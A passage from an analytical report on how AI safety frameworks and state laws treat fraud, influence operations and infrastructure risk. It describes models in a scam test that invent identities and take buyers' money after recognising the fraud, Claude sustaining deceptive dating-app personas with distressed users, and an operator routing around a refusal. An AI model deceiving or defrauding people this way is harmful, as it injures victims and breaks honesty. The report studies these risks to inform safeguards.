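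The laws don't consistently follow the Forum's reasoning either. The Forum lists a cyberattack that causes a financial market crash as an example of a catastrophic scenario, but under SB 53 the fall in share prices would not count toward the $1 billion.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies to the argument as it applies to OpenAI's fifth criterion. He concedes that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out. But some harms damage the ability to respond. If a model became extremely persuasive, people might never try to undo its effects, because "you (and others) would be persuaded not to." In such a case, what matters is whether anyone would still reverse the harm, not whether they could in theory.

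Mowshowitz also objects to defending only against dangers that a company can describe in advance. OpenAI included a category for "unknown unknowns" in its first framework but dropped it from the second. The Forum says developers can study how people use their models, consult outside experts and revise their frameworks when a new risk appears, though it also warns against becoming too speculative. Revision should work for dangers that appear with some warning, which probably includes most fraud, but it offers little protection against the sudden harms that the Forum considers the best reason to have a framework.

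### Small losses that add up

The two fraud cases show a different weakness. SB 53 might cover one and cannot cover the other because the criminals organized themselves differently, even though the losses are the same and the model may have given the same help. If the number of operators rose from fifty to a thousand, total losses would reach $25 billion, which is in the range that the Frontier Model Forum considers catastrophic, but no single incident would come near the legal threshold.

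This matters more for AI models than for most dangerous products, because one model can serve millions of people at once and a new capability reaches all of them, including fraudsters. Fraud also tends to consist of many separate operations, so the single-incident clause leaves out the form large losses are most likely to take. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* touches on this, noting that the definition covers only specific types of risk and only harms above a high threshold.

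California's legislators had an alternative in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack or a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* also uses the plural "incidents" when summarizing the threshold. The bill's wording did not extend to ordinary fraud, but it shows that a definition can count the combined damage from several attacks. OpenAI already does something similar for biology, where the harm behind its High threshold includes more frequent attacks as well as more likely ones.

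One good argument for the single-incident clause is that it ties the damage to something identifiable that the model did. More than a billion people use AI, and if a developer had to add up every loss in which its model played some part, almost any popular model would pass $1 billion, even though many of those losses would have happened anyway. But a definition could instead count only the additional losses that the model causes, as uplift does for biological weapons. Those losses would be hard to measure, but that isn't a reason to assume they are small.

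The second reply again relies on correction. A developer has fifty chances to notice fifty operations, and what its investigators learn from the first few should help them stop the rest. The developer may catch most of the operators if they work one after another. But it may first learn of them from news reports if they all start in the same month and their requests look like ordinary customer service. Someone also has to add up the losses. SB 53 does not require developers to report a $25 million fraud, so the state could receive no reports while the total passed $1 billion.

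The single-incident clause makes more sense as a rule for reporting disasters than as a guide to which capabilities a developer should test. Regulators need to know when a disaster has happened, and a disaster is a single event. But everyone who uses a model can draw on its capabilities, so the relevant measure for testing is the harm all users could do together.

California has not scheduled any review of the clause. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but it need not consider the definition of "catastrophic risk." New York's law is more flexible because, from 2028, the office in charge of the RAISE Act must publish an annual report that includes any updates it recommends to the law, which could include counting related incidents together.

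## Fraud and scams run at scale

Fraud takes a lot of labor because someone usually has to talk to each victim. A scam that brings in a few dollars at a time is only worth running if that labor is cheap, and some gangs get cheap labor by forcing people to do the work. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) cites an estimate by UN investigators that hundreds of thousands of trafficked people have had to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Language models can now hold many of the same conversations for a few cents each.

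### Which parts of a scam AI can do

A scammer typically has to find victims, win their trust, keep them talking and collect the money. AI helps most with winning trust and keeping victims talking. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026), a paper on disrupting automated scams, describes systems that look up details about a victim, imitate a persona and keep up a conversation across several channels. The FBI says scammers also use AI to make fake social media profiles, cloned voices and identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Fang and colleagues, cited by Squire, built voice agents that carried out common phone scams from start to finish.

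People still do much of the work of attracting victims and collecting their money. A model can tailor a message to each victim, but someone has to place the advertisement or publish the app that brings victims in. Collecting the money is even harder to automate. Scammers commonly move it through mule accounts, which belong to people recruited with fake job offers or romance scams, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026). Models can't hold these accounts, though they can write the job offers. Victims may also ask for proof that they are talking to a real person, such as a live video call, and some scammers still hire people to provide it.

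### The dating-app network

In April 2026, Anthropic caught a studio that used Claude to build more than 20 fake dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks, Claude ran more than 4,700 personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people and accounted for about 2.36 million messages.

The apps targeted users in the United States. About three in four profiles in a user's feed were AI personas, and the rest belonged to real gig workers. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users could refill by buying in-app coins, so the studio had a reason to keep them talking. The studio's software also generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

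The studio needed the gig workers for things Claude could not do, mainly live video calls and following users back on social media. It paid them for each message, call and follow. Their conversations were partly automated, with a small model from another company suggesting three replies for the worker to choose from. The studio used another model to create profile pictures. Each AI company therefore saw only part of the operation.

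The messages average at most about 500 per persona, or 36 a day, and at most about 94 per user, or just under seven a day. These are upper limits because Anthropic's counts of personas and users are minimums. A single chat would not look strange at this rate, since people who like each other on a dating app can easily exchange seven messages a day. The total of almost 170,000 messages a day is much harder to explain innocently. Sending that many would take about 350 people, each sending one message a minute for eight hours.

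The chats themselves also showed little sign of fraud. The studio told the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. The fraud was in the advertising and in how the studio charged for messages, neither of which appeared in the chats. Claude noted the harm but stayed in character in a few exchanges, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

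An investigator who could see all the studio's accounts together had much more evidence, including thousands of personas following the same fixed sequence of conversational stages. But the studio had spread its activity over many throwaway accounts, most of them connected to Chinese proxy networks that resell access to AI models. Anthropic notes that its broader defenses against account abuse often catch such accounts. A similar studio that paid for an ordinary account in a country Anthropic serves would not trigger those defenses, and investigators would depend more on noticing the fraud itself.

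### Testing whether models will run a scam

The dating apps show what one group of criminals did with Claude. Squire, of the security company F-Secure, tested ten models on a simpler fraud, common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace, in which the buyer pays for delivery of free furniture that never arrives. In the test, the seller offers free patio furniture but asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, or $35 now and $35 on delivery if the buyer hesitates.

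Each model played the seller in 120 conversations, and a second copy of the same model played one of four types of buyer, ranging from credulous to guarded. The seller's instructions were to get the buyer to send money and to discourage pickup. They contained no jailbreak and never used the word "scam." The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn.

| Model playing the seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left or no result |
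|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Running both sides of all the conversations cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents for each payment. Even a half payment of $35 would be about 1,400 times that amount. A real scammer would have other expenses, such as creating marketplace listings and payment accounts, which the experiment left out.

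Three of the four types of buyer paid in about nine out of ten conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The guarded buyer, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found, paid in only 21%. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM often won this buyer over by making up a name or phone number. Kimi gave the guarded buyer a made-up number 16 times and got the money every time. Advice to check a stranger's identity is therefore less useful if the person checking accepts a phone number as proof.

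The models sometimes went ahead with the fraud after noticing it. In 472 conversations, the seller flagged a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. It refused or warned the buyer in 194 of these and agreed to payment on delivery in 136, but took the money in 133. In one of those 133, Claude Sonnet's reasoning included the line "I do intend to deliver," although it had no furniture to send.

Squire also found that refusals are a poor measure of a model's safety. Claude Opus refused only three times, but it usually protected the buyer by agreeing to payment on delivery. GPT never refused. It agreed to payment on delivery in 29 of its 30 conversations with the guarded buyer, but took money from the less careful buyers. A test that counted only refusals would score the two models almost the same, even though buyers paid GPT more than three times as often.

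The 61% figure is not an estimate of how many people would fall for the scam, because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture and accept a delivery fee. People may be more suspicious. The figure may also overstate the models' willingness to commit fraud, because a model could follow the seller's instructions believing the delivery was real. That matters less for judging safeguards, since a real scammer would not tell the model about the fraud either.

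Other researchers have measured models' ability, rather than their willingness, to get money out of someone. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a payment from another model that has just received $100. OpenAI has reported the results in system cards, and Google DeepMind has used a similar test called Money Talks. Mai and colleagues tested how much models help a human scammer with romance and impersonation scams over several turns. Developers could build on this work to measure fraud uplift before release, so the difficulty of measuring it is not a strong reason to leave fraud out of a framework.

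### How much money people lose

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, up from $16.6 billion the year before. Online fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the 2025 losses, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. People over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion to internet crime, 37% more than in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

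The FBI's annual report gave figures for AI-related scams for the first time. KTVU puts them at 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, almost the same as the average for online fraud in general. Nothing in these figures suggests that AI makes individual scams more lucrative, though it could make them more numerous.

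The $893 million is an unreliable measure of the harm that AI adds. It leaves out victims who never realized that AI was involved, and the dating apps' users had no way to tell the personas from real people. But it also includes money that criminals might have stolen without AI. Measuring uplift would require estimating how much less they would have stolen with their older methods, which can't be done from complaints to the FBI.

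Many victims also never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that, counting unreported losses, Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group built its estimate from FBI data, and both amounts are about seven times the FBI's, so the estimate offers little independent evidence about AI's share.

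International figures are less official. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-governmental group, estimates that consumers in Southeast Asia lost $23.6 billion to scams in a year, according to Md Nur's *How Meta is helping Southeast Asia fight a US$23.6 bil 'scamdemic'*. The estimate covers scams in general, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

Fraud losses currently attributed to AI are far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. They are also spread over thousands of complaints, so the single-incident clause in state law would exclude nearly all of them. To justify tracking fraud, a developer would have to argue from what more capable models could do.

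### Meta's threshold for fraud

Meta has made that argument. The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company applied to its models in June and July 2026, still lists large-scale fraud among its catastrophic outcomes. This outcome, Cyber 3, covers large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams." In the corresponding threat scenario, an AI system makes scams much cheaper or faster to run by automating tasks such as choosing victims, grooming them and moving the money.

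Meta gives two examples of capabilities that would make fraud possible at this scale: managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts across social media and financial services, and moving stolen funds through chains of accounts with little human help. These are the parts of a scam that still depend heavily on people, so Meta has defined the outcome around bottlenecks that a better model might remove.

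Because of this listing, Meta rates a model as high risk if it could substantially contribute to the fraud scenario, and deploys it only after safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower. But Meta has published much less detail about how it would reach that rating for fraud than for hacking. A model that solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, has to take harder tests. For fraud, Meta plans to study current scams, identify the largest bottlenecks, and then build a test and set a threshold for each relevant capability.

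Meta already uses a test, developed by Charlemagne Labs, that measures whether a model can stay believable and consistent while trying to manipulate someone over several turns. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), Muse Spark by itself complied with 68.8% of the test's requests. Inside Meta's own assistant, which adds further guardrails, compliance fell to between 0.1% and 0.4%. Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that reasons for longer, refused every request in the assistant. Those refusals are good for safety, but they meant Meta could not use the test to measure how capable a scammer the new version would be.

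For the next model, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) did give a capability score of 5.1 on social engineering, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5.5, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta could not rule out that the model posed a high cybersecurity risk without safeguards, and added protections before releasing it. Meta rates cybersecurity as a whole, however, so the rating doesn't show whether fraud alone would have required those protections.

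The guardrails seem to work better against requests that look like manipulation than against ones that look like ordinary selling. GPT-5.4 complied with 0.5% of the requests in the Charlemagne Labs test, yet the later GPT-6.1 played the furniture seller in all 120 of Squire's conversations. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Squire also accessed Muse Spark Open through another hosting company, so the guardrails in Meta's assistant probably did not apply.

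Meta included large-scale fraud in its framework even though its criteria require the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI has the same requirement, which seems to be the hardest of its criteria for fraud to meet. It isn't obvious, for example, how a romance scam that lasts for months would meet it. Meta's decision suggests that such criteria don't necessarily rule out fraud for other developers, although Meta sets no minimum loss in dollars, which makes fraud easier to include. It doesn't show whether those developers considered fraud and rejected it.

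### Whether banks, telecoms and platforms should stop fraud instead

A scammer has to reach a victim and collect the money, whichever model writes the messages. Phone companies can block suspicious calls, platforms can remove fake accounts, and banks can delay transfers. These measures also work against scams that don't use AI. A single platform can matter a great deal, as a British regulator found that Meta's products played a part in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*.

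AI developers can only control the models they serve. Squire reached DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, the three models that buyers paid for most often, through outside hosting companies, so the developers' investigators would have had no account to ban. If Anthropic and OpenAI blocked every scammer, many could move to one of these models. Technical defenses also can't address some of the causes of scams. Schneier's *Use of Generative AI in Scams* quotes a primer's argument that scams exploit conditions such as insecure work and therefore call for social remedies too.

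This is a strong argument for giving banks and platforms the main job of blocking fraud, but they have weaknesses that developers could help with. Banks look for signs such as an unfamiliar device or a stolen password. In many scams the victim makes the payment personally, so these signs look legitimate, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*. Banks may also have too little incentive to look harder. A Senate investigation found that the three largest of the banks that own Zelle, a US payment service, reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023.

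Platforms also have mixed incentives, because they earn money from ads that scammers buy. Meta told Platformer that fraud accounted for less than 10% of its revenue, but did not give a more exact figure. It also told Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham that it had reduced user reports of scam ads by 58% over 18 months.

The dating apps had several of these weaknesses at once. The studio designed them to look harmless when Apple and Google reviewed them for their app stores. Users paid by buying coins inside an app, which a bank could easily take for ordinary spending, and the chats took place where a phone company would not see them. Anthropic could examine the conversations and the instructions behind them, evidence that the companies closer to the victims lacked, and it passed what it learned about the apps to Apple and Google.

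Developers can also test a model before its release, which banks cannot do. If a developer found that a new model was much better than earlier ones at managing fake accounts, it could warn banks and platforms in advance, even if it could not reliably block individual scammers. Banks would then have time to tighten their checks on new accounts.

Some companies have begun to cooperate. Meta (2026) announced in March that it had signed a voluntary accord against online scams. The accord's members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Match Group, which owns dating apps. Meta does not name Anthropic as a member. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a tool that helps people in Southeast Asia spot possible scams as they happen, and argues that defenders gain a lasting advantage by sharing the warning signs that AI finds.

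Researchers have also proposed ways to make automated scams more expensive. *Your Token Is Gone* suggests making scammers' models use more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. At the prices in Squire's experiment, costs would have to rise more than a thousandfold before a $35 payment no longer covered the conversation. Mule accounts may be a better target because scammers can't produce them as cheaply. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* has AI agents pose as victims and models the accounts as a limited supply that runs down over repeated encounters. This defense still depends on banks being willing to close the accounts.

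## Influence operations and manipulation

People who run influence operations usually want belief or attention rather than the audience's money, so they don't need mule accounts. AI can help them in three ways. It can change one person's mind in conversation. It can write articles and posts in bulk, even if none is especially persuasive. It can also help build and run a network of fake accounts that makes an opinion look more popular than it is. Developers can measure persuasion in conversation before releasing a model. A capability test would reveal little about the other two uses, because they rely on ordinary writing and coding, which every frontier model does well. For those uses, developers have to find out who is using the model and for what.

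### How persuasive models are in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

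The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

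| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems therefore shifted opinion by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

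Most of the advantage seems to come from how much information a model can deliver. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily get them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could get people to act, using 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they opened a separate website and entered a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

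The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but gained signatures mainly from existing supporters. A developer that tested only whether its model changes opinions could therefore underestimate how well it would mobilize a movement's existing supporters.

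It is less clear how long these effects last. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four chatbots from 2025 and measured attitudes immediately after the conversation. The best evidence on persistence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Hackenburg and other colleagues contacted some participants again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. If the newer effects faded at the same rate, a 13-point shift would shrink to about five points, which could still matter in a close election.

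However, none of these experiments shows that AI could swing a real election. The researchers paid participants, whereas voters can ignore a stranger's message. Nobody argued the other side, as a rival campaign would. Signing a petition takes little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to more demanding behavior. They suggest that a would-be manipulator's main obstacle is getting people to engage at all, rather than choosing the right rhetoric.

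That obstacle may be smaller if people come to the conversation for some other reason. The users of the fake dating apps, for example, had all chosen to chat. There is no sign that the studio used those chats for politics, but a similar app could.

### What influence operations use AI for

Real influence operations mostly use AI for bulk writing and administration. Investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI rate the reach of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category 6. Higher categories mean the content spread to a wider public.

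Anthropic describes nine influence operations in its September 2026 threat report. One was a commercial network that it traced to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The agency used Claude to write original articles and to rewrite real journalists' work with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, under the names of invented reporters. About 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters promoted the articles.

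Anthropic found that all this output drew little engagement from real people, and it rated the network Category 2. The scale of the operation also helped expose it, because the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

A much simpler operation in the Central African Republic reached more people than the 70 new websites did, because it used a radio station that already had listeners. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station. The operator also had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president, and recommend which staff to keep based on partly political scores. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants to provoke security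 action against them. Claude refused, so the operator switched to anonymous sources. Anthropic rated this operation Category 4 because the station broadcast the content every day and local news outlets carried it.

OpenAI reported a similar pattern in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). One of its two cases was a Russian campaign in Latin America run behind a fake research organization, the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, local people hired by the center wrote much of its published research themselves, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

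The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In one report, they said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. It rated the campaign Category 5, the highest level of any operation it has disrupted, but cautioned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

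In OpenAI's other case, operators from Iran used ChatGPT to polish articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Roughly a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also wrote batches of social media comments, which few people liked or answered. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2.

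| Operation | How its content reached people | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |
| LKM Company's news sites | Its own websites and X accounts | 2 |
| Iranian comments | Social media | 2 |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | Videos on several social media platforms | 3 |
| Talking points in the Central African Republic | An FM station, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |
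| Iranian articles | About a dozen online publications | 4 |
| Russian front organization in Latin America | Press coverage in several countries | 5 |

The operations that reached the most people used media outlets that already had an audience. OpenAI noticed the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. AI cuts the cost of producing articles to almost nothing, but it doesn't bring them readers. OpenAI said its two latest cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age," with AI making some of the work easier.

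View counts can also exaggerate an operation's influence. OpenAI found that a YouTube channel belonging to the Stop News operation had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but saw no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them. The main X account of Newstop Africa, one of the operation's fronts, had 172 followers.

The Breakout Scale has the opposite weakness when an operation depends on private conversations. Anthropic found that people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had used Claude to impersonate a real activist on Telegram. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2, which fairly describes how far its content spread but doesn't show how many contacts changed their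 minds. This case comes closest to what the persuasion experiments measure, and the contacts had more reason to engage than strangers would, because they thought they knew the person.

Much less evidence is available on covert operations around the US midterm elections of November 2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest threat reports came out before the vote, and neither connects its cases to the midterms, although LKM Company's network did target American readers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China and focused on AI policy rather than any candidate. Six days before the vote, Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that OpenAI was watching for rogue model behavior and for people who broke its terms.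 A war room can speed up a response, but its existence doesn't show how much interference there was or how much OpenAI caught.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion as a potential catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. The company reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could produce any content within its ability at almost no cost.

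OpenAI's framework had four risk levels for persuasion. A Low model was about as persuasive as a poor-quality article. A Medium model was as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a random person. A High model matched a "country-wide change agent," and a Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was Medium or lower.

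Today's models are clearly more persuasive in conversation than a randomly chosen person, so they exceed at least one of the benchmarks for Medium. It is much harder to tell whether they are High, because a national political figure persuades people through reputation, organization and access to an audience, none of which can be measured in a 14-minute chat. OpenAI could have chosen a more testable benchmark, such as elite debaters, but its original wording would have made any particular model's rating easy to dispute.

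OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would now track only capabilities that met its five criteria for severe harm. It would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI did not identify in the announcement which of the criteria persuasion failed to meet.

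These substitutes can prevent some misuse. OpenAI can use the Model Spec to instruct a model to refuse manipulative requests, and investigators can ban the people who make them. But unlike a threshold, neither helps OpenAI predict how persuasive its next model will be. The restrictions on campaigning also depend on the company recognizing a campaign, and an operator who asks for a news article in the style of a local journalist may not reveal that it is part of one.

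When OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, it also removed the category that came closest to covering scammers who talk victims into sending money. OpenAI had placed its tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion, and had mentioned scams and targeted phishing when explaining the Medium level.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in its legal framework in May 2026, but without risk tiers. It called manipulation a new area of systemic risk, even though the company had divided it into four levels more than two years earlier. The framework is also inconsistent. One passage states that many of these risks "are best addressed" through measures such as monitoring after release, but a later one says only that they "may be."

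### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Under the wording at the time, a model reached the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with the model, and one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result.

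This wording covers persuasion in conversation. It would probably not cover most of LKM Company's work, because the readers of its articles never interacted with Claude. It also leaves Google DeepMind to decide what counts as "substantially" and "severe," so a test result alone can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

The tests are fairly broad. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), researchers had people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India interact with a model on public policy, finance and health. They measured how often the model used manipulative techniques separately from how well it changed people's beliefs and behavior. Some decisions had real stakes, which makes the results more informative than survey answers. Measuring both beliefs and behavior is a considerable strength, because changes in opinion and behavior did not correlate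 in the petition experiments.

Google DeepMind published earlier results from these tests with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and reported that the model had not reached the threshold. That result is a year old and applies to one model, so it is weak evidence about newer ones. It is also consistent with the finding that AI out-persuades champion debaters, because a model can be better than any human at changing opinions on a policy and still fall short of a threshold that requires severe harm.

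### Whether monitoring can replace testing

OpenAI's argument for monitoring fits the known operations well. The Russian operators in Latin America needed a plausible front organization, unsuspecting employees and journalists who would pick up their stories. A test of how well ChatGPT changes minds would not have predicted their success, and they could have used a less persuasive model to write the same reports to their superiors. Investigators learned from those reports what the operators were trying to do, who they answered to and which events they claimed to have caused, information that no test before release could have provided.

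Monitoring can also reveal an operation before the public sees it. Anthropic notes that social media companies usually notice a campaign once its posts are circulating, whereas an AI developer may see people choosing targets and writing material. Anthropic's investigators connected LKM Company's 70 sites to a single account, a link that would be hard to find by looking at the sites one by one.

But the same cases show how late monitoring can be. Anthropic says it disrupted the LKM network early, before it had built a real audience, but the network had already published thousands of articles. The first of the Iranian articles that OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025, 15 months before the company published its findings. OpenAI may have banned the accounts before it published, and the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start, but monitoring did not prevent dozens of articles from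 reaching real publications.

Developers also rely on one another and on outsiders to find influence operations. Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. It found the one in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform despite an earlier ban. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news in fixed batches. OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that operators may also use different companies' models at different stages, as the dating-app studio did.

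Some of these failures call for better monitoring, such as faster sharing between companies, and a persuasion test would not fix them. The more serious objection is that past operations show only what people did with past models. If the next model made it practical to hold persuasive conversations with a million voters, OpenAI's investigators would learn this only from the first group to try it. A test could show this before release, so the company could warn election officials and social media platforms.

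Monitoring is also least able to measure the damage done in private conversations. Anthropic says it cannot see an operation once the content goes live, so it relies on public sources to judge what happened next. Those sources can show how far a fake article spread, but they rarely include one person's chat with a supposed friend. Mowshowitz argues, in objecting to OpenAI's criteria, that very persuasive models could leave people unwilling to undo the harm. The objection applies here too, because someone who has changed their mind has no reason to complain.

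Testing persuasion is practical, though it takes more effort than running an automated exam, because the most convincing experiments need thousands of human participants and OpenAI releases models often. Outside researchers have already measured the persuasiveness of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on a common scale, and Google DeepMind runs its own tests. OpenAI could run experiments with human participants on its most capable models and use simulations, which take less effort, for minor updates.

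A better reply is that OpenAI might not know what to do with a bad result. Persuasion is unusually dual-use. The ability that helps a foreign government mislead voters also helps a charity raise money, and the experiments measured it by having models argue for ordinary policies and real charities. A model that refused to persuade anyone of anything would be useless to campaigners, advertisers and many teachers. Unlike a biology classifier, which can leave most customers unaffected, a persuasion classifier could interfere with a large share of normal writing.

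This is a good reason not to copy the biological safeguards, but a threshold could require milder measures. OpenAI could review accounts that hold political conversations with thousands of people, or require their operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI. It could also shorten and slow the replies in those conversations, since doing so reduced AI's persuasiveness to that of the coached debaters. An operator could still run many copies at once, so this would reduce the danger without eliminating it.

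Monitoring and testing therefore protect against different things. OpenAI's argument supports monitoring but doesn't show that testing is unnecessary. The argument also doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't see people's conversations with those models.

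## Attacks on critical infrastructure

Developers protect power grids, water systems, hospitals and transport networks better than they protect people from fraud or influence operations, mainly because some developers have capability thresholds for hacking. But these thresholds are based on how well a model can break into computers in general. The harm from an attack on infrastructure also depends on what the computers control and whether the attacker knows how to make the equipment fail, and developers have published much less about these two factors.

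### Office networks and control systems

A water company usually has an office network for email, billing and customer records. It also has industrial control systems, which run pumps, open valves and set chemical doses. Companies generally put a barrier between the two, so an intruder who gets into the office network does not automatically control the pumps.

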